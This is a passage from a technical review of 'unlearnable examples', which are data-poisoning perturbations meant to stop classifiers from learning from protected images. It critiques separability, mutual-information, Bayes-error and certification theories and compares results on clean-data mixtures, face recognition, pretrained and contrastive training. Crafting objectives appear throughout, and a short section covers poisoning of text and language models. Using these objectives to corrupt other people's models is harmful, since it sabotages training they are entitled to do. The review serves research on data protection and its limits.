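$$(p-a)(d-s_y\cdot s_k)+x\cdot(s_y-s_k).$$

The attack has the same effect on this classifier as reducing the poison budget from p to p − a. If a budget of ε makes the data separable without a defence, a budget of a + ε keeps it separable under adversarial training. The proof requires a gap ε that is proportional to √(log(NC)/d) and does not depend on the defence budget. For CIFAR-10, the formula above gives a gap of about 73/255, but the measurement suggests that about 8/255 is nearly enough. The theorem is stated for any linearly separable poison, but the proof covers only sign patterns like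 these.

Another theorem says that a poison budget of four times the defence budget is enough, provided that

$$e^{-da^2/8}+e^{-d/50}\ \le\ \frac{1}{2NC}.$$

On CIFAR-10, this condition requires a defence budget of at least 48/255 and so allows a poison budget of about 194/255, three quarters of the brightness range. The proof also lets perturbed pixel values go outside the valid range. Zhu and colleagues use the theorem to explain why adversarial training at 2/255 fails against poisons of 8/255, but the theorem's condition does not hold at those budgets.

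Both theorems show that a linear classifier can fit every image the adversarial trainer might use, but not that a deep network will learn the same rule. To argue that it will, Zhu and colleagues rely on experiments and on earlier evidence that networks learn nearly linear functions first. The table combines two of their measurements for poisons of 8/255. "Linear fit" is the share of training images that a linear classifier fits when the poison has only the remaining budget, p − a. "Accuracy" is the clean test accuracy of a network adversarially trained without data augmentation.

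| Defence budget | Remaining budget | Coarse grid: linear fit, accuracy (%) | Error-minimizing noise: linear fit, accuracy (%) | Robust error-minimizing noise: linear fit, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/255 | 99.87, 19.86 | 99.99, 10.09 | 78.49, 25.30 |
| 2/255 | 6/255 | 99.65, 29.57 | 99.97, 10.13 | 74.62, 28.50 |
| 4/255 | 4/255 | 98.32, 72.13 | 99.87, 69.92 | 69.03, 46.01 |
| 6/255 | 2/255 | 89.06, 77.03 | 93.15, 76.53 | 61.29, 76.69 |

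Subtracting the budgets gives only a rough estimate for the two kinds of error-minimizing noise, because they are not sign patterns. Still, separability does not predict when adversarial training works. At a defence budget of 4/255, the remaining perturbation would leave the first two datasets almost separable, yet accuracy already recovers to about 70%. Robust error-minimizing noise is much less separable but does more harm at that budget.

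### Mutual information between clean and poisoned features

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* argues that linear shortcuts are an incomplete explanation. Linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data still reach more than 30% accuracy on clean images, while deep networks can fall to 10%. The paper proposes an explanation based on mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another:

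$$I(Z,Z')=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\right].$$

The hypothesis is that poisons work by lowering the mutual information between Z, the victim network's features for a clean image, and Z′, its features for the poisoned copy. Mutual information is zero when Z and Z′ are independent. When it is low, what the network learns from poisoned images should be of little use on clean ones.

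The link to class covariance comes from splitting mutual information into entropies, which measure uncertainty. If each list of features can come from only one class Y, then

$$I(Z,Z')=H(Y)+\mathbb{E}_Y\big[h(Z'\mid Y)\big]-h(Z'\mid Z).$$

The first term is the entropy of the labels, which the poison does not change. (The published proof leaves it out, which does not affect the choice of poison.) The second is the spread of the poisoned features within each class, and the third is the uncertainty about the poisoned features that remains once the clean ones are known. If the poisoned features in a class are close to Gaussian, with m dimensions and covariance Σ_Y, then

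$$h(Z'\mid Y)\approx\frac{m}{2}\log(2\pi e)+\frac12\log\det\Sigma_Y.$$

Packing each class's poisoned features more tightly therefore lowers mutual information, provided the third term stays the same. The paper's derivation is heuristic because it treats that term as constant for a given crafting method and training algorithm. For example, halving every poisoned feature would shrink the covariance but leave mutual information unchanged, because the third term would fall by the same amount as the second.

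The resulting attack is the mutual-information poison from the earlier tests, which makes features more similar within each class and less similar between classes. The main term of its loss compares features by their direction, and a smaller term reduces the distances between them. With a poison budget of 8/255, the attack lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95% on CIFAR-10, 1.17% on CIFAR-100 and 1.03% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

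| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean data (%) | Mutual-information poison (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.45 | 9.95 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 91.95 | 17.39 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 89.77 | 31.79 |
| Adversarial, 6/255 | 87.54 | 45.55 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 85.10 | 70.56 |

The distance term, which reduces covariance most directly, contributes little to the attack. Accuracy under standard training was 10.09% without the distance term and 51.65% without the similarity term. The attack's strength therefore comes mostly from the similarity term, which also separates the classes, an effect the covariance argument does not require.

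### How well mutual information tracks the damage

Mutual information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional features, so *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* estimates it on one-dimensional projections of the features. The estimate was 0.7122 for clean data, 0.6747 for random noise, between 0.5622 and 0.6400 for eight existing poisons, and 0.4969 for the paper's new poison. Three other estimators gave different values but a similar trend.

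The rank correlation between the fall in mutual information and the fall in accuracy was 0.78. This includes harmless random noise and the new poison, which was designed to have low mutual information. For the eight existing poisons alone, the correlation calculated from the published numbers is only 0.57, which is weak evidence with so few points. Autoregressive noise had the lowest mutual information of the eight but only the fifth-lowest accuracy.

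A more direct test added a penalty on estimated mutual information to two existing poisons. With error-minimizing noise, the estimate fell from 0.6400 to 0.5336 and accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. With adversarial poisoning, the estimate fell from 0.5871 to 0.5183 and accuracy fell from 11.21% to 10.01%. These results support using mutual information to guide the design of poisons, although the penalty may also have changed other properties of the noise.

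The paper also proves, under Gaussian assumptions, an upper limit on the clean error that rises as mutual information falls. A higher limit allows more error but doesn't cause it. The limit includes the term 4(H(Y) − I), and H(Y) is about 2.30 for ten equally common classes. Once mutual information is below about 2.05, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the error rate.

### Maximising the Bayes error

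The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, one that knows the true probability of every class for every input:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c p(c\mid x)\Big].$$

It is above zero when identical inputs can have different labels. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to raise it. They estimate the class probabilities at each training example by a weighted vote of the others, in which nearby examples count for more. They then choose perturbed inputs x′ to solve

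$$\max_{\|x'_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ 1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_c\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf{1}[y_j=c]\,s(x'_j,x'_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x'_j,x'_i)},\qquad s(u,v)=e^{-\|u-v\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The method increases this estimate with projected gradient steps, as in PGD. For images, it measures similarity between ResNet-18 features but applies the budget to the pixels.

The guarantee is that, with small enough steps, the estimate will not fall. It applies to a surrogate computed from the training sample, not to the Bayes error of the data distribution. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but the gradient can jump when two classes tie for the largest vote.

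Zhang and colleagues also prove that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the sample grows. In a one-dimensional example, their estimate was 0.1426 and the exact value was 0.1427. But part of their error bound is proportional to 1/√(nσ^d), where d is now the number of features. A ResNet-18 produces 512 features, so with σ = 0.5 the sample would need far more than 2⁵¹² examples to make that part small. The theorem also assumes an ordinary random sample, but the method chooses the perturbed examples together to raise the estimate. Finally, a high Bayes error for one network's features doesn't imply a high Bayes error for the images, since the features may discard information that another network could use.

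Even a real increase in the Bayes error of the poisoned data does not necessarily reduce accuracy on clean data. Suppose a single number distinguishes cats from dogs, with class means of −1 and +1 and normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. The best threshold is zero, and the error is 2.3%. If a poisoner moves each class 0.5 towards the other, the Bayes error of the poisoned data rises to 15.9%. The best threshold is still zero, so a classifier trained on the poisoned data still has an error of 2.3% on clean data.

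On CIFAR-10, the method raised the estimated Bayes error from 0.0565 to 0.2453. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed data with standard training had 28.12% accuracy on clean images. A Bayes error of about 25% cannot by itself explain the network's 72% error. The perturbations probably also mislead the network, perhaps by giving images features of other classes.

### Certifying the accuracy of nearby networks

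Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, look for an upper limit on the clean accuracy a trainer can achieve. They train a reference network on the poisoned data, add Gaussian noise to its weights many times, and measure the clean accuracy of each noisy copy. Let θ̂ be the reference weights, σ the standard deviation of the noise and A the clean accuracy. Their certificate is

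$$\inf\{t:\Pr[A(\hat\theta+\xi)\le t]\ge\bar q\},\quad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I),\quad \bar q=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right).$$

If someone moves the centre of the noise by a distance of at most η and draws a network at random, there is a probability of at least q that its accuracy will be no higher than the certificate. With q = 0.9, σ = 0.8 and η = 1, q̄ is about 0.994. The 99.4th percentile of accuracy around the reference network is therefore an upper limit on the 90th percentile around any centre within a distance of 1 from that network.

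Wang and colleagues also craft a poison for this test by computing class-wise error-minimizing noise while randomly perturbing the crafting model's weights. With q = 0.9 and σ = 0.8, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 10.10% for η = 0.1 to 13.72% for η = 1. They computed each figure from 1,000 noisy networks with 99% confidence.

The theorem covers weights drawn at random from these distributions, but a trainer obtains weights by optimization. Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s separately on the poisoned data and found that corresponding weights differed with a standard deviation of only 0.01. They argue that the certified set can therefore cover such networks. But a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so these differences add up to a distance of about 33, much more than the certified shift of 1. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25, the smaller of the two levels they used,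 typically moves the weights by about 830. Trained networks lie in the certified set only in the sense that Gaussian noise could in principle produce any weights, and the 90% probability does not apply to them.

Useful networks can lie very close to a poisoned one even if adding random noise to its weights almost never produces them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the reference network on a fifth of the clean training images, and its accuracy rose only from 10.68% to 12.98%, but they had trained that network to tolerate noise in its weights. When they trained a network normally on the same poison, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 11.62% to 72.37%, mostly through weight changes with a total length below 1. Large noise can also lower accuracy by itself, so a low certificate is not necessarily due to the poison.

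### Comparison with shortcuts and non-robust features

The separability theorems are a mathematical version of the shortcut explanation. Neither accounts for why adversarial poisons cause particular mistakes. The theorems also don't cover autoregressive noise, which works without being linearly separable.

Mutual information is compatible with both the shortcut and non-robust-feature explanations, but it does not capture one difference between them. A poisoned network could respond to every clean cat image as it does to poisoned images labelled "dog", and make a similar one-to-one exchange for every other class. Its accuracy on clean images would be zero, but mutual information could still be high because the network's response to a clean image would predict its response to the poisoned copy. The non-robust-feature explanation predicts errors of this kind for class-targeted poisons. The attack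 derived from mutual information looks more like a shortcut, since it gives each class a distinctive and consistent set of features, but it does more harm than ordinary shortcuts when the poison and defence budgets are equal.

The certificate does not depend on which features the network uses, and the poison crafted for it is a variant of error-minimizing noise. The certificate adds a way to measure unlearnability but no new explanation for it.

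Raising the Bayes error should make the poisoned images themselves harder to classify, whereas a shortcut makes them easier. Zhu and colleagues found that networks trained on error-minimizing noise classify held-out poisoned images almost perfectly. The Bayes error of those data must therefore be close to zero, so a strong poison does not need a high Bayes error. The same measurement on Zhang and colleagues' images would help show how their poison works. Accuracy well above 75% on held-out poisoned images would mean that the true Bayes error is lower than their estimate and that the network has found a pattern that predicts the labels.

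## Tests under conditions closer to real use

The proofs and most of the experiments so far assume that the poisoner changes every training image, and that the victim trains a network from random weights using the labels. In practice, a company that scrapes photographs may also have clean ones from other sources, crop and resize the ones it scrapes, and start from a network already trained on other images. Each of these differences can weaken a poison, and some remove nearly all of its effect.

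### Mixing clean and poisoned images

Fowl and colleagues poisoned part of the training set with adversarial perturbations of at most 8/255 and left the rest clean. They then trained one network on the clean part alone and another on the whole set.

| Share of images left clean | CIFAR-10: clean part alone (%) | CIFAR-10: poisons added (%) | ImageNet: clean part alone (%) | ImageNet: poisons added (%) |
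|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30 | 85.34 | 45.18 | 47.81 |
| 20% | 87.90 | 88.23 | 53.48 | 54.24 |
| 50% | 92.48 | 92.20 | 62.79 | 61.20 |
| 80% | 93.90 | 93.65 | 64.65 | 63.95 |

With half of CIFAR-10 clean, adding the poisoned images lowered accuracy by 0.28 points. This is good protection for a data owner, who needs the images to add nothing to what the trainer already has. But it does almost no harm, so it would be of little use to a saboteur, who needs the images to make the network worse than it would be without them.

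Fowl and colleagues call a poison effective if adding poisoned images to the clean training data does not significantly raise accuracy. Their own poison fails this test when only 10% of CIFAR-10 is clean, because adding the poisoned images raises accuracy by three points, far more than the variation between runs. Adding the same images without the poison would have raised accuracy by about 12 points, so the poisoned images gave about a quarter of that gain.

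Clean images probably weaken the poison because they lack the planted pattern. To fit them, the network has to learn the photographs' own features, and it can then recognise clean test images even if it also learns the perturbations.

The comparison with the clean part alone is necessary to interpret the 92.20% accuracy. The clean half accounts for all of it, so the figure doesn't show that the poison failed. Cai and colleagues made the same comparison for *FUSE*, their poison that spreads its signal across frequencies. Older poisons protected less when they covered only part of the data, while *FUSE* stayed closest to the clean-only baseline at most proportions.

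### A poison that lowers accuracy in a mixture

Zhang and colleagues, who craft poisons by raising an estimate of the Bayes error, report a very different result. Training on half of CIFAR-10 alone gave 91.16% accuracy, and adding the other half with their perturbations reduced it to 69.68%.

The training routine is unlikely to explain the difference. Training on only the clean images gave accuracy close to that of Fowl and colleagues, and in the same experiment, adding images with error-minimizing noise raised accuracy slightly, to 92.51%. The full clean dataset gave 95.12%, so the images with noise provided about a third of the gain they would have provided without it.

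The method can take clean images into account by holding them fixed and changing only the poisoned ones. A poisoned cat image could then end up close to clean dog images in the feature space of the network used to craft the poison. Because it is still labelled "cat", it would act like a mislabelled dog image.

This can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial poisons also give images the features of other classes, yet they did little harm in a mixture. The difference may come from knowing which images will stay clean, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the experiment used the version of the method that has this information or took half the images from a fully poisoned set. A useful test would combine the poisoned half with clean photographs that the method had never used.

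Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that unlearnable examples cannot substantially reduce accuracy when only part of the dataset is perturbed, and call this a fundamental property. The 69.68% result would be a counterexample if other researchers reproduced it.

### Poisoning every image of one class

The clean images help much less if none of them belongs to the protected class. When Cai and colleagues perturbed only the bird images in CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean birds fell to nearly zero, and the other classes were largely unaffected. Error-minimizing noise had a similar effect.

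When every training image of a bird is poisoned, the network can learn to identify birds by the added pattern. A clean image of a bird lacks that pattern, so the network assigns it to another class. This setup is closer to that of someone who perturbs all of their own photographs but has no control over anyone else's.

### Face recognition

Fowl and colleagues tested this situation on WebFace, a large collection of labelled faces, by perturbing only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. A recogniser trained on clean data identified those people 86% of the time. Error-minimizing noise lowered this rate to 16%, and class-targeted adversarial poisons lowered it to 8%. Fowl and colleagues again needed an already trained crafting model, in this case a WebFace recogniser.

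Wang and colleagues tested their poison against adversarial training, named "inducing noise", on photographs of the ten people who appear most often in WebFace. Poisoning lowered accuracy from 89.18% to 27.46% under standard training and from 81.34% to 40.82% under adversarial training.

A face often occupies a small part of a photograph and must be cropped and resized for a recogniser. In *Unlearnable Faces*, Oh, Park and Lee (2026) placed WebFace faces on photographs of scenes, added the perturbations, and then cropped and resized each face to 112 by 112 pixels. They trained networks on these images from random weights.

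| Protection | Full-size faces, 50 people: accuracy (%) | Crop and resize, 25 people: accuracy (%) | JPEG before crop and resize, 25 people: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 7.4 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 18.0 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| Extraction-aware noise | 1.6 | 6.8 | 20.8 |

Both older poisons worked on full-size faces but failed almost completely after cropping and resizing. Cropping discards the noise outside the face, and resizing weakens the fine detail of the noise that remains. Confining error-minimizing noise to the face helped only partly, leaving accuracy at 37.0%.

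The last row of the table is Oh and colleagues' own method. It includes the crop and resize, written as T, in the error-minimizing objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T(x_i+m_i\odot\delta_i)),y_i\big).$$

The mask m is 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere. The loss depends only on what remains after T, so the optimization does not favor detail that resizing would remove. About 93% of the noise's energy is in frequencies that remain after resizing, compared with 33% when the method leaves out T.

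The noise also worked on three other architectures, which reached accuracies between 4.4% and 9.1%. Random guessing among 25 people would score 4%. JPEG compression before the crop, which a website might apply to an upload, weakened the noise's effect considerably. The test does not show how the noise would affect a recogniser that starts from pretrained weights.

### Victims that start from pretrained weights

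*When Priors Backfire* tests poisons on networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the poisoned data with no weights frozen. The table gives a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images.

| Training data | CIFAR-10, random weights (%) | CIFAR-10, pretrained (%) | CIFAR-100, pretrained (%) | SVHN, pretrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 84.10 | 55.73 | 90.96 |
| Error-minimizing noise | 16.42 | 61.82 | 55.53 | 37.55 |
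| Robust error-minimizing noise | 15.18 | 74.46 | 55.22 | 76.45 |
| Synthetic blocks | 13.54 | 54.20 | 36.98 | 38.91 |
| Game-theory poison | 13.25 | 23.17 | 54.09 | 39.68 |
| BAIT, the paper's own poison | 10.18 | 14.40 | 20.77 | 14.37 |

Error-minimizing noise had almost no effect on the pretrained network on CIFAR-100, but it remained quite strong on SVHN. This may be because ImageNet photographs resemble the CIFAR images much more than they resemble SVHN's house numbers.

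The paper's explanation is that a pretrained network already has features that separate the photographs by content. It can connect those features to the labels without learning the planted pattern. Three observations support this:

- Replacing the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, made the poison steadily more effective.
- On error-minimizing noise, the pretrained network's weights changed about as much as they did on clean data, and much more than those of a network that started from random weights.
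- The pretrained network's accuracy on clean test images rose along with its accuracy on the poisoned training images, so it was learning features of the photographs.

The training settings may also contribute. The pretrained networks used a low learning rate and reached only 84.10% on clean CIFAR-10, about ten points below what a ResNet-18 usually reaches from random weights. A higher learning rate might make pretrained networks more vulnerable. Wu and colleagues found that further training on one-pixel data ruined a network that had already learned CIFAR-10, so good starting features do not always protect a network.

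#### Overriding the photograph's content

BAIT gives each class one perturbation and trains it to override the content of photographs from other classes. For two different classes i and j, the objective is

$$\min_\delta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),y^j)\big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),y^i)\big].$$

The right-hand part trains a pretrained crafting model on correctly labeled images carrying their own class's noise, just as the victim model will later be trained. The left-hand part adds, for example, the dog noise to a photograph of a cat and adjusts the noise until the model classifies the image as a dog. The procedure starts with wrong classes that are plausible under the model, then uses random ones, and ends with the least plausible. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.68% with only the first stage and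 14.40% with all three.

Pretraining the crafting model is not enough by itself. Error-minimizing noise crafted on a pretrained network still left accuracy at 59.84%. This is probably because such a network soon classifies the photographs correctly without the noise, so the loss is already low and the noise can reduce it only slightly. BAIT avoids this by tying the noise to a different class from the one in the photograph.

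BAIT has clear limits. On CIFAR-100, where chance accuracy is 1%, four pretrained architectures kept between 37% and 46% of their clean accuracy. Perturbations crafted on CIFAR-10 left accuracy at 24.22% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression at quality 10 restored accuracy to 68.08%, not far below the 73.95% for clean images compressed the same way.

### Supervised and contrastive learning

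A trainer can also have the network learn features without using the labels. In contrastive learning, the network receives two randomly altered versions of each image and learns to match them with each other and distinguish them from other images. The trainer can then fit a simple classifier to these features.

*Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) found that poisons made for supervised learning did not carry over to unsupervised learning, and that poisons made for unsupervised learning did not carry over to supervised learning. Contrastive learning extracted useful features from data with error-minimizing noise and reached high accuracy. This would be expected if the noise is a shortcut that encodes the label, because contrastive learning trains a network to tell individual images apart. A pattern shared by all cats does not help distinguish one cat from another, so the network is less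 likely to rely on it.

*Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024) tested poisons against supervised learning and four contrastive methods, and judged each poison by its worst result across these methods. This measure suits a data owner, who cannot choose the trainer's method. Poisons crafted with the contrastive method SimCLR worked well against it but much less well against two others, BYOL and MoCo. One family of contrastive poisons barely affected supervised learning on CIFAR-100.

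The paper's own poisons were crafted using only supervised learning, yet their effect varied less between contrastive methods. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best of these poisons kept accuracy at or below 7.5% under every method tested.

A poison that works across learning methods may still fail in other conditions. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* also proposes a poison meant to work on both kinds of learning. In *When Priors Backfire*, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this poison reached only 10.67% accuracy when it started from random weights, but 82.72% when it was pretrained. The poison also gave almost no protection in Oh and colleagues' face tests, even without cropping or resizing.

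### Text, audio and generative models

Researchers have planted shortcuts in other kinds of data, mostly for classification. Zhang and colleagues' review, *SoK*, describes several of these methods. *PosCUDA* extends the class-wise blurring of *CUDA* to speech recordings, and another method applies three-dimensional transformations to point clouds, which are sets of points in space that represent objects. *RegText* plants textual shortcuts against language models, and *ExpShield* inserts random tokens (words or parts of words) to increase the model's errors when it generates text.

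An image poisoner may be limited to shifting each pixel value by 8/255, or about 3% of its range. This limit has no direct counterpart in text, where a poisoner has to insert, delete or replace whole words. Readers may notice even one such change, and the number of changes is a poor measure of how noticeable they are. In a sound recording, a poisoner can shift each number slightly, but a limit on the size of each shift is a poor measure of what people hear.

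Adversarial training is also harder to apply to text. The proof by Tao and colleagues allows any measure of distance, so a trainer could in principle defend against every text within a given number of insertions. But PGD relies on small continuous steps, which text doesn't allow, so the trainer would need another way to search the possible edits.

According to the review, extending shortcuts to generative tasks remains challenging. A classifier outputs a single label, so a simple pattern can replace everything else it would need to learn about an image. A model that generates text or images has to produce many details, and one pattern cannot predict them all. Glaze and Nightshade, two tools that artists can use against image generators, instead move an image's features towards those of another style or subject, so their results are not evidence about label shortcuts.

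### Deployment and the permanence of released data

The evidence for unlearnable examples is still experimental, and no published study seems to have measured whether they stopped a company from training a useful model. Huang and colleagues wrote on their project page that they planned to develop an app, but did not describe one in use. Li and colleagues list robust training methods, visible artefacts and the amount of computation needed to generate the noise among the remaining obstacles.

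The closest case to real use is Fawkes, a related tool that perturbs photographs so that a face recogniser will associate the person with misleading features. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) reports that Fawkes had been downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021. The number of downloads does not show how many people it protected, and users could not check whether it protected them, because they had no access to the recognisers that companies were training.

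Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that no such tool can give lasting protection, because users cannot change photographs that someone has already copied. The protection fails if the trainer later uses even one training method that defeats the poison.

The trainer can defeat the poison without even knowing about it. Fawkes, released in July 2020, was ineffective against MagFace, a face-recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey, a similar tool from January 2021, failed against a recogniser based on CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released the same month.

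A trainer who does not want to wait can use the public tool to make before-and-after pairs, as in *BridgePure*, and train a recogniser to give both versions similar features. This attack worked against both tools. Secret randomness for each user might prevent it, but designing such a tool was still an open problem, and a trainer could still choose to wait.

Better perturbations do not protect photographs that are already public. A user could switch to BAIT today, but a company could still train a pretrained network on earlier photographs that carry only error-minimizing noise. It could also ignore the new photographs, since a recogniser trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably identify that person at 30. Temporary protection may be enough for data that soon lose their value, but photographs of faces stay useful for years.

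Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that these tools can leave people worse off, because some will post photographs they would otherwise have kept private. They see legal limits on facial recognition as the only real hope for users.
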